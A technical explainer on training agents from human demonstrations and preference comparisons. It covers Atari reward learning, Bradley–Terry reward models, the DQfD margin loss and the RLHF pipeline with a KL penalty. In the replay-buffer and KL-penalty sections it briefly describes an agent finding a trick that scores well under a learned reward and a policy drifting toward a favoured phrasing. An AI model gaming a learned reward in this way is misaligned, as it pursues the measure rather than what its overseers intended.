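# Training agents with human demonstrations given at the start and preference comparisons gathered during training

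## What demonstrations and preference comparisons are

A person can teach an artificial agent a task by doing it while a computer records every move, or by watching the agent's own attempts and picking the better ones. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the picks are called preference comparisons. Both come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At each step, it receives an observation (such as the current picture on the screen) and picks an action (such as pushing the joystick left). Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, nowadays usually a neural network, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run of the task. In the standard setup, the environment also returns a number called the reward after every action, and training changes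 the policy to increase the total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less. In Atari games, the score provides a ready-made reward.

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which one. A rough substitute is risky because training will increase it whether or not the robot gets better at the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the example of machine translation, where researchers rate accuracy with an automatic measure, the BLEU score, but optimising that score directly produces degenerate translations. They attribute the difficulty to the user having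 only an implicit understanding of the objective. She can recognise good work, and may be able to do it herself, but she can't state the rule.

### Two channels and three roles

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) train an agent without any reward from the environment. A human has an intention for the agent's task, which the agent never observes, and conveys it through demonstrations and preference comparisons. The demonstrations are several whole trajectories of a human doing the task. In each preference comparison, the human watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The agent tries to match the intended behaviour as closely as it can, partly by imitating the demonstrations and partly by maximising a reward that a second network infers from the human's feedback.

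The demonstrations are available from the start, while the comparisons are gathered as the agent trains. This is partly because a person can record a demonstration before any agent exists, but can only compare clips of the agent's behaviour after it has acted.

"The human" in the description above covers three roles: having the intention, giving the demonstrations (the expert) and making the comparisons (the annotator). Ibarz and colleagues name the last two and allow one person to fill both, but they used different people in their experiments. The expert was a professional game tester. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. In most of the runs, a program replaced the human annotators and chose whichever clip had earned more points in the game. Such a synthetic annotator is cheap and lets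 researchers run many more experiments, but using one requires already having the true reward.

It is harder to say who held the intention. With the synthetic annotator, the game's score stands in for an intention, since it determines every answer and the researchers also use it to measure success. The contractors were probably guided by a mix of the score, the written instructions and their own ideas of good play. The tester presumably wanted to win, but lost at Pong by eight points on average and never did better than a draw. A demonstration therefore expresses an intention only as well as the expert can carry it out.

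Theoretical treatments mostly avoid the question of whose preferences an agent should follow by assuming there is only one human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a game between one human and one robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not initially know. Leike and colleagues also assume one agent and one user, and explicitly leave out the question of whose preferences to follow.

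### Behavioural cloning

The simplest thing to do with demonstrations is to treat them as labelled data. Each observation in the recordings is an input, and the action the expert took is the correct answer. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the expert's actions more probable, by minimising

$$-\sum_{(o,a)} \log \pi(a \mid o)$$

over all the recorded pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$. This is behavioural cloning. It involves no reward, and the agent need not act at all while it learns.

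Imitation alone can also produce a policy that performs worse than the demonstrator. For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) had one person play each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times, then trained a network to predict which of the 18 joystick actions the player chose. The network scored below the demonstrator in every game. In most games it could not reproduce all of the player's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may rely on information that is missing from the agent's input, the last four frames of the screen.

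Errors can also compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the recordings offer less guidance, so the next action is likely to be worse. Researchers have discussed this since the 1980s, when a network trained on human driving turned out to have no examples of a car far from the middle of its path. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. The problem looks milder when the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work in which changing only the training loss stopped the error from worsening with task length. *Is Behavior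 Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that many experiments showing an advantage for methods that keep consulting the expert during training never separated out the effect of the loss. An Atari joystick has a fixed set of actions, so the exponential result doesn't by itself explain the poor Atari scores.

### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison gives the agent no action to copy, and it doesn't show which of the agent's actions led an annotator to prefer one clip to another. The usual solution is a reward model, a second neural network that takes an observation and outputs a number, which the agent uses as its reward. Leike and colleagues describe the benefit as separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The person only judges outcomes, and reinforcement learning is used to find which actions led to them.

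The annotator never supplies numbers, though. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. So there has to be a rule connecting the network's numbers to the annotator's choices, and the one nearly everybody uses is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the model's rewards over all the observations in the first clip, and $R_2$ the same sum for the second. The probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is then

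$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Suppose the rewards sum to 2 over the first clip and to 1 over the second. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probability that the first clip is preferred is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess uses the difference between two players' Elo ratings in a similar way, to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

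Training uses the formula to look for rewards that would have made the annotator's answers likely. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. In the example, if the annotator prefers the first clip, the loss is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the two sums. If the annotator prefers the second clip, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with a push nearly three times as strong. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip and pulls the two sums together. When the annotator says that the clips can't be compared, Ibarz and colleagues discard the pair.

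To allow for mistakes, the training also assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%. Without an allowance like this, a single careless answer about two very different clips would badly distort the rewards.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and denies that using it commits anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number. The text also notes that the comparisons leave the reward underdetermined outside the situations they cover. Some information is lost even within those situations. A synthetic annotator gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model can learn the difference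 in size only if the comparisons happen to include pairs that link the two through values in between. This matters in games where one rare event is worth far more than everything else.

### What each channel lacks on its own

Ibarz and colleagues combine demonstrations with preference comparisons because each has drawbacks. Their first complaint about demonstrations is that the demonstrator has to be familiar with the task and know how to do it. A judge need only recognise a good outcome. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. It is hard to imagine anyone demonstrating a backflip by setting the forces on the robot's joints by hand. (The judges were the researchers themselves, so an outsider might have needed longer.) It is still an assumption that judging is easier than doing, and Leike and colleagues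 label it as one. They claim it holds for many tasks rather than all, and name yes-or-no questions as an exception unless the user also wants an explanation of the answer.

The other complaint is that imitation can't take an agent significantly beyond human performance. An agent that averages out the expert's occasional slips might do slightly better than the expert. But the recordings contain no information about which moves would have been better than the expert's, so the agent can't learn from them to do much better.

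Ibarz and colleagues object that comparisons are slow, providing only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. They estimate 750 comparisons an hour, which fits the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable, so an hour yields at most 750 bits and probably far fewer, though the "equally good" option raises the limit somewhat. An hour of demonstration at 15 steps a second contains 54,000 choices among 18 actions, which gives a limit of around 225,000 bits. The useful information is much less than that, since most joystick movements are easy to guess from the one before, and many of the others reflect the player's habits and have no bearing on the goal. Even so, demonstrations provide far more information per hour. At these rates, the largest set of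 comparisons in the 2018 experiments (6,800) would take a person about nine hours, while the demonstrations for a single game took from about 12 to 84 minutes.

Comparisons also depend on the agent producing clips that differ enough to compare. An agent that begins with random moves may spend its early training in one small part of the game, and two clips of it bumping into the same wall give the annotator no reason to prefer either. The problem is worse in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, because the synthetic annotator often finds no points in either clip and records a tie. The annotator then provides even less than the usual few hundred bits an hour, and the reward model learns little about the parts of the game the agent hasn't reached.

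Ibarz and colleagues expected demonstrations to ease both problems with comparisons by leading the agent to places it would not find by itself and letting the human communicate faster. They expected comparisons to let the agent do better than the demonstrator it imitates. In experiments, the results differ a lot from game to game.

### Where the combination came from

Researchers had studied both demonstrations and preference comparisons before 2018. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Far too many reward functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. They therefore added heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy does clearly better than the alternatives. In *Apprenticeship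 Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) presented an algorithm that may not recover the expert's unknown reward function but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward. This is enough for an apprentice, though the expert's performance remains the benchmark.

Researchers had also trained agents from comparisons before 2017, but only on small problems, some with just four degrees of freedom, and with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to deep neural networks. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance it reached with the true reward. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed, and in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. The human-feedback results come from a single run per task, so the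 exact rankings are somewhat uncertain.

In the same year, Hester and colleagues used demonstrations to give a reinforcement learner a head start. Their agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each available action. It trains first on the human recordings alone and then on a mixture of the recordings and its own play. Unlike the pure imitator, it could improve on its teacher, and it beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. But its reward was the game's own score, so the method as it stood could not be used for tasks without a built-in score.

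The 2018 setup combines demonstrations with preference comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues reused Hester's algorithm and the same demonstrations for nine Atari games, but replaced the game score with a reward model. A version of this combination is now routine in training language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a basic recipe of fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

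## The view that demonstrations start the policy and preferences set the reward

The 2018 Atari agent and the usual recipe for language models both rest on the view that demonstrations should train the policy and preference comparisons should train the reward model. The reason is that demonstrations show what to do in a given situation, while comparisons show which results are better. Training the policy on the learned reward then improves it beyond the demonstrations.

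### The case for separate jobs

The main argument for this view is that demonstrations are a good starting point but a poor goal. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with a reward model. They point out that training on the written summaries only makes those texts more probable. It doesn't penalise an invented fact more than a wrong synonym, and it pushes the model to reproduce every summary in the dataset, including the bad ones. These faults matter less if demonstrations only have to bring the model to a reasonable level, because comparisons can then teach it which mistakes are serious.

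Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found some direct evidence for this view. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on answers written by contractors. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which would normally be a signal to stop. But longer training improved both people's ratings of the model's answers and the scores from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. They therefore trained for 16 passes and used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the demonstration-trained model to use.

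Comparisons can't provide the starting point, though. An untrained language model, like an Atari agent that begins with random moves, produces nothing worth judging.

Keeping demonstrations out of the reward also avoids rewarding the agent for copying the expert's mistakes. The game tester who usually lost at Pong could still show the agent how to follow the ball with the paddle. If the reward model had learned to score the tester's play highly, training might have pushed the agent to lose in the same way.

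Using demonstrations to start the policy and preferences to set the reward also has a technical advantage, because the designer doesn't have to convert one kind of signal into the other. Hester and colleagues describe rewards and demonstrations as "mathematically dissimilar training signals" and warn that naive ways of combining them can be disastrous. A reward measures how good a result was, while a demonstration only identifies the action somebody took. But both still change the same policy network, so the designer has to make sure that training on the reward doesn't erase what the network learned from the demonstrations.

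### The Atari protocol

Ibarz and colleagues train the policy and the reward model in the following order:

1. The expert records the demonstrations.
2. The policy trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches of 32 steps each.
3. The policy plays the game, and the program cuts random clips from its play and pairs them up.
4. The annotator compares 500 pairs. (In some runs, the program adds pairs in which a clip from a demonstration automatically wins.)
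5. The reward model trains on these comparisons for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
7. The main loop runs 500 times. In each round, the policy plays 100,000 steps and learns from the learned reward, the annotator compares new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

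The policy trains on the demonstrations twice because of a circular dependency. The reward model needs comparisons, and these require clips of an agent that can already play a little. The pretraining in step 2 has to produce that agent before meaningful rewards are available. In the protocol outline, this step is behavioural cloning, but the actual runs also included the part of the loss that uses rewards, with the small random numbers that an untrained reward model produces. Ibarz and colleagues regard this noise as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

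The pretraining in step 6 is necessary because Q-learning needs a reward for every step it trains on, including the expert's steps. Hester and colleagues had logged the game's points alongside the player's moves. The 2018 setup doesn't allow the agent to use those points, so the demonstrated steps have no rewards until the reward model has learned from some comparisons. The order also avoids a danger that Christiano and colleagues had noticed when working without demonstrations, which is that an agent learning from an untrained reward model could pick up a bad policy and never unlearn it. They reduced this risk by training the reward model before letting the agent learn from it.

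The experimenters also blacked out the on-screen score and hid the signals that a life or a game had ended, because the agent could otherwise have learned part of the goal without human feedback. In the schedule with the most comparisons, the annotator compares 6,800 pairs, which cover at most 340,000 steps of play. That is less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps, so the reward model has to estimate the reward for the rest.

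### The policy's objective

The policy network in these experiments doesn't output probabilities. For each of the 18 joystick actions $a$, it outputs an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the total future reward that follows from taking that action on observation $o$, with each later step counting 1% less than the one before. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

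$$J(Q) = J_{Q}(Q) + \lambda_2\, J_E(Q) + \lambda_3\, J_{L2}(Q).$$

The term $J_Q$ is the Q-learning loss, which ties the estimates to the learned reward $\hat r$. In its simplest form, for a step that leads from observation $o$ to observation $o'$, it is

$$\left(\hat r(o) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. This requirement is the Bellman equation. Suppose the network values the expert's action at 0.5, the reward model gives the step 0.05, and the best next action is worth 0.4. The target is then $0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.446$, so the loss pulls the estimate down slightly from 0.5. (The version that Ibarz and colleagues use also looks three steps ahead and takes the value of the next action from an older copy of the network,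 which keeps the target steadier.)

The term $J_E$ is the large-margin loss, and it applies only to the expert's steps. If the expert took action $a_E$, it is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(o,a_E),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin to 1. Take the expert's action at 0.5 again and let the best rival be worth 0.2. With the margin added, the rival counts as 1.2, which is the largest value in the brackets, so the loss is $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. The agent would already choose the expert's action in this situation, but the loss keeps widening the gap until it reaches 1. If the rival were worth −0.5 or less, the loss would be zero.

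The last term, $J_{L2}$, penalises large network weights so that the network doesn't simply memorise a small set of recordings.

Hester and colleagues explain why training needs both the Q-learning loss and the margin loss. The recordings contain only one action for each situation, so they provide no evidence about the values of the other 17. Q-learning uses the highest value at the next step, and some of the untested actions will have high values by accident, which then spread back through all the earlier estimates. The margin loss prevents this by keeping the values of untested actions below the value of the expert's action. On its own, though, it only ranks the actions within each situation and doesn't connect the values at one step with those at the next, so reinforcement learning would have no consistent estimates to build on.

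The test used two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, with the game's own score as the reward. Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Two earlier methods that put demonstrations in the agent's memory but had no supervised loss also did much worse. A third method, which used an ordinary classification loss instead of the margin loss, did much better than the methods without a supervised loss, though not as well as the full algorithm. With only two games, the results are better evidence that some supervised loss is needed than of the exact form it should take.

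*LIFT* (2018), which applies the algorithm to computer systems, points out that the margin loss also leaves open how the actions the expert didn't take compare with each other. Each update pushes down only the highest-valued of these rivals, which can be slow when there are many actions. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a strict version that averages over every rival within the margin. With rivals valued at 0.2, 0.1 and −0.7, the ordinary loss is 0.7 and pushes down only the action valued at 0.2. The strict loss is 0.65, the average of 0.7 and 0.6, and pushes down both actions within the margin. In earlier work on building structures from blocks, where rewards were rare, the strict version did considerably better on many tasks.

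### How the demonstrations stay in force

In the Atari setup, the demonstrations do more than start the policy. Q-learning agents store their experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on random samples from it. In the 2018 experiments, the buffer holds a million steps of the agent's own play, and new steps replace the oldest ones, but the expert's steps are kept permanently. Whenever a batch includes an expert step, both the Q-learning loss and the margin loss apply to it, throughout training.

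The expert's steps are also drawn more often than they would be if every step were equally likely. The chance of drawing a step grows with its priority, which is the size of its last prediction error plus a small constant. Ibarz and colleagues add a bonus of 3 to the priority of the expert's steps. If an expert step and an agent step both have errors of about 0.05, the expert step is nearly eight times as likely to be drawn. The demonstrations for Private Eye contain 10,899 steps, which would be about 1% of a full buffer, but the bonus would raise their share of the batches to around 8%.

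Keeping the demonstrations in the buffer permanently seems to matter. Hester and colleagues tested a method that filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start and later let the agent's own play overwrite them. It performed poorly, though it also lacked pretraining and a supervised loss. In their own algorithm, the share of demonstration steps in the batches grew during training on the hardest exploration games. They suggest that the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches screens it hasn't seen before.

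Even if the margin loss never switches off, the agent can learn to play better than the expert, because the loss acts only on observations from the recordings. On those steps its effect is strong. In the example with values of 0.5 and 0.2, it pushes the value of the expert's action up about nine times as strongly as the Q-learning loss pulls it down. But when the agent reaches a similar screen and tries a different action, that step goes into the buffer without any margin loss, and Q-learning moves the action's value towards the reward it led to. If the reward is good enough, the agent can learn to depart from the expert there. How easily this happens depends on how much of what the network learned from the expert's screens carries over to the agent's. A poor expert can therefore hold the agent back for a long time, so Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing the margin loss out, with mixed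 results.

Each time the program draws a batch from the buffer, it computes the rewards by running the observations through the current reward model. It doesn't store rewards in the buffer, because the agent would then keep learning from outdated ones. For example, the agent might find a trick that scores well, and the annotator might then mark down several clips showing it. Once the reward model has trained on those answers, every stored step showing the trick gets a lower reward, including steps the agent took long before the correction.

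When comparisons of the agent's clips change the reward model, the rewards on the expert's recorded steps also change, though the recorded actions stay the same. This is an advantage of keeping demonstrations and preferences separate, because the annotator can come to disagree with the expert without anyone editing the recordings.

Christiano and colleagues were worried about the changing reward, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which had worked well with changing rewards before. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and learn mainly from fresh experience. Ibarz and colleagues showed that a Q-learning agent with a large memory can work too, and recomputing the rewards is probably part of the reason.

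### Training the reward model

The reward model takes the same four frames as input as the policy, but not the agent's action, because Ibarz and colleagues found that including it brought no improvement. The reward model and the demonstrations therefore have unusually separate roles, since the learned reward depends only on what appears on the screen and the expert's choice of joystick movements reaches the policy through the margin loss.

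Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Christiano and colleagues had chosen this length based on how annotators spent their time. With very short clips, annotators needed a while to understand what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this held, since longer ones conveyed more per clip but less per frame.

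After dropping the pairs that the annotator couldn't compare, the program fits the network to the remaining answers, ties included, with the Bradley–Terry formula and the 10% allowance for random answers. If $\hat P$ is the probability from the formula, the training uses

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

The allowance matters most when the model is confident and the annotator disagrees. If the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.1%, the loss without the allowance is 6.9. With the allowance, the probability rises to about 5% and the loss falls to 3.0, close to the maximum for any single answer. Christiano and colleagues justify the allowance by noting that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better.

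Overfitting is a serious risk. At the start, the reward model has only 500 comparisons, and more than a third of them are held back to check its predictions. Each remaining pair is used around 2,500 times over the 50,000 initial batches. To stop the model from memorising these pairs, Ibarz and colleagues add random noise to the images, randomly switch off parts of the network during training, and penalise large rewards and large weights. The penalty on weights grows automatically when the loss on the held-back pairs rises more than 50% above the loss on the training pairs. Ibarz and colleagues dropped one safeguard from the earlier work, an ensemble of reward models whose disagreements helped choose which clips to show. The ensemble had done no better than choosing clips at random, and it slowed training.

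Finally, the program shifts and rescales the rewards every 100,000 steps so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05 over the annotated clips. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, because the agent experiences the game as one endless episode, and adding a constant to every reward then changes the value of all actions by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either, but it does affect training, because the settings of deep reinforcement learning algorithms suit rewards of a particular size. Christiano and colleagues chose 0.05 so that they could keep the settings they used with the real game score. Ibarz and colleagues arrived at the same number by experiment and call it important for stability.

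In the combined setup, the reward scale also affects how much weight the demonstrations get. The margin of 1 is in the same units as the Q-values, which grow in proportion to the rewards, so doubling all the rewards would halve the margin's relative weight. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin equals 20 standard deviations of the reward for a single step, which gives the demonstrations a lot of weight. Although the demonstrations and the comparisons enter the objective in different places, the designer still has to decide how much one counts against the other, and the reward scale helps determine that balance.

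### The language-model version

For a language model, the observation is the prompt plus the response so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to predict them token by token, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. In the second stage, contractors rank four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, which a reward model learns to predict using the Bradley–Terry formula. This reward model scores whole responses, whereas the Atari one scored single observations. In the third stage, the fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 prompts and learns to raise the reward model's scores through PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm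 that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The demonstrations no longer appear as data in the third stage. They act through the model that the first stage produced, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Training starts from this model, and a penalty discourages the policy $\pi$ from moving away from it. For prompts $x$ and the policy's own responses $y$, the objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right],$$

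where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a response a probability of 2%, and the policy now gives it 8%. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.139 points. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the program usually charges the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

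The effect is easiest to see in the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, derive a formula of the same form for whole trajectories. For responses to a prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The fine-tuned model supplies the initial odds, and the reward model multiplies them. Suppose the fine-tuned model chooses response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, but the reward model scores B one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses B about 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it chooses B about 65% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, almost always. A response that has zero probability under the fine-tuned model still has zero probability under the best policy, however high its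 score.

This formula has no term for where training began, so if training found the exact optimum, the demonstrations would affect the policy only through the penalty. Real training stops well short of the optimum. The policy learns from responses it produces, so its starting point determines which responses it ever tries. With $\beta = 0$, the demonstrations would influence the policy's training only through that starting point.

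Stiennon and colleagues, who had used the same objective for summaries, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Both are reasons to keep the policy near some reference model, and the fine-tuned one is a convenient choice, but neither depends on the demonstrations being good.

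The penalty can also define part of the goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked annotators to judge only the style of a continuation, such as how positive it sounded, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference was a language model trained on existing text, so the standard for coherence came from human writing. This is perhaps the clearest case for giving human writing and comparisons separate roles, since neither alone described the whole task.

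Experience with the choice of reference model supports keeping the policy close to the supervised model. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers considered starting each new round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy and using that policy in the penalty too. But reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of that policy's outputs, and at one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened by saying somebody "reflects". They went back to the latest supervised model for both purposes, because a penalty for moving away from a policy that has already drifted preserves the drift.

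The demonstration and preference channels are less separate than the three stages suggest. Ouyang and colleagues build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They also shift its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations average zero. The shift doesn't change which responses the policy should prefer, but starting from the fine-tuned network could affect how the reward model generalises. In Atari, Ibarz and colleagues found that copying weights from the policy to the reward model made training unstable. The results may differ because a language model has already learned much that is useful for judging text, while both Atari networks had to learn from scratch.

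### The margin loss and the KL penalty compared

The margin loss and the KL penalty both keep the demonstrations influencing the policy while it trains on a learned reward. The margin loss applies to the expert's recorded steps, so it affects the rest of the game only as far as the network generalises. Because the fine-tuned model assigns a probability to any response, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, including answers to prompts for which no contractor wrote a response.

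This lets the KL penalty apply in more situations, but also makes it depend on the fine-tuned model's predictions. If those predictions are wrong for an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the penalty keeps the policy close to them anyway. The margin loss doesn't depend on a second model, but it can fail when the agent's situation differs slightly from the recordings. Ibarz and colleagues discovered this by accident when the blacked-out score area was slightly misaligned between the demonstrations and the agent's own frames. This cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

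The margin loss and the KL penalty also respond differently when experts disagree. Suppose two demonstrations show different actions in the same situation. The margin loss can't put each action a full point above the other. As long as their values are within a point of each other, the average loss is 1 whatever the difference, so it doesn't help training choose between them. Supervised fine-tuning would learn to give each action a probability of 50%, and the KL penalty would then penalize both equally. This second approach suits text, where a prompt can have many good responses.

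The margin loss and the KL penalty also trade off differently against the reward. The margin loss falls to zero once the expert's action is far enough ahead of the others, and it treats every expert step alike, including mistakes. The KL penalty has no such threshold. Any move away from the fine-tuned model is penalized, and the policy should make the move if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. Both trade-offs depend on the scale of the learned reward. With the KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. The 2019 work on style rescaled its rewards to a standard deviation of 1 to keep their scale consistent across training.

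Some methods mix the two approaches. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to their objective that kept training the model on ordinary text from its original training data, because reinforcement learning had made it worse at some standard language tasks. *Safe RLHF* (2023) follows the same procedure but uses the fine-tuning demonstrations instead of the original training data, which was unavailable. Its policy therefore keeps training on the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty also applied. This is the closest counterpart in language models to the permanent expert steps in the Atari buffer.

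The KL penalty also works with Q-learning. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) builds it into a method that estimates the value of each token, and reports results competitive with PPO on two standard datasets with a small, one-billion-parameter model. The penalty can also be used without a reward model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) applies it when training with PPO on problems where a rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, although the new method it proposes omits the added penalty.

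In both the Atari and the language-model versions, the demonstrations influence what the policy does, while the comparisons determine what counts as success. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general objective, which measures how well a single set of parameters explains the comparisons and, with weight $w_1$, the demonstrations, assuming that the policy is the best one for the learned reward. Setting $w_1 = 0$ splits the problem into two steps, first fitting the reward model to the comparisons and then optimising the policy against it. This may take much less computation than solving both together, but the reward model is not trained on what the demonstrations reveal about the expert's preferences. Li and colleagues argue that this wastes information, especially when comparisons are scarce.

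## The view that both channels are evidence about one reward

A person who steers a robot arm around a box to reach a target shows the robot which movements to make, and also that she doesn't want the arm to hit the box. If the demonstration only trains the policy, the robot learns the movements. When somebody moves the box, repeating those movements may make the arm hit it, though she still wants the arm to avoid it. A reward learned from the demonstration could therefore help when copying the recorded actions fails.

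The main reason to treat demonstrations and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about a single reward is that demonstrations can then help correct the reward model. When good comparisons are scarce, reinforcement learning optimises the policy against an inaccurate reward model. Demonstrations used only to initialise the policy can't correct that model, and a KL penalty at best limits how far the policy follows it. The other reason is the waste of information that Li and colleagues object to.

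Learning a reward from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert does better than a barely trained agent.

### Automatic labels

Ibarz and colleagues made this assumption in some of their 2018 runs. The program took every clip from the 500 pairs it first sent to the annotator, matched it with a random clip from the demonstrations, and recorded the demonstration as the winner. Each pair has two clips, so this produced 1,000 extra comparisons without any extra human labelling. They made up two thirds of the reward model's initial training data. The program added no more after that, so by the end of the longest schedule they were 1,000 of 7,800 comparisons.

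In tests with the synthetic annotator, the automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, which are all hard to explore. The labels mattered most in Private Eye, where adding comparisons without them made the agent much worse than plain imitation. With automatic labels and the longest schedule, the agent averaged about 52,000 points. Hester's algorithm had reached 42,500 with the game's own score as its reward, and the expert averaged 72,415.

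The automatic labels probably helped because points are so rare in two of these games, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, that many of the synthetic annotator's answers are ties. An automatic label is never a tie, and it trains the reward model to rate the screens the expert reached above those where the early agent wanders, even when neither clip includes any scoring. The agent still fell far short of the expert in Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 3,000 points to the expert's 33,220.

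Automatic labels can also be wrong. The program picks short clips at random, so a label can rank a dull moment of expert play above a moment when the agent scored. An expert who plays badly is a worse problem. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the best approach is to dig a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. The game tester never did this and averaged 38 points. Automatic labels lowered the agent's scores in this game, which Ibarz and colleagues blame on the quality of the demonstrations. The agent still averaged 85 points, so the labels didn't limit it to the expert's level. Breakout scores also vary a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovers the tunnel, and each setup had only three runs. In the other five games, the labels made no significant difference.

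Ibarz and colleagues also asked for comparisons between two clips from the demonstrations, hoping to cover more of the game, but this didn't change performance.

### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

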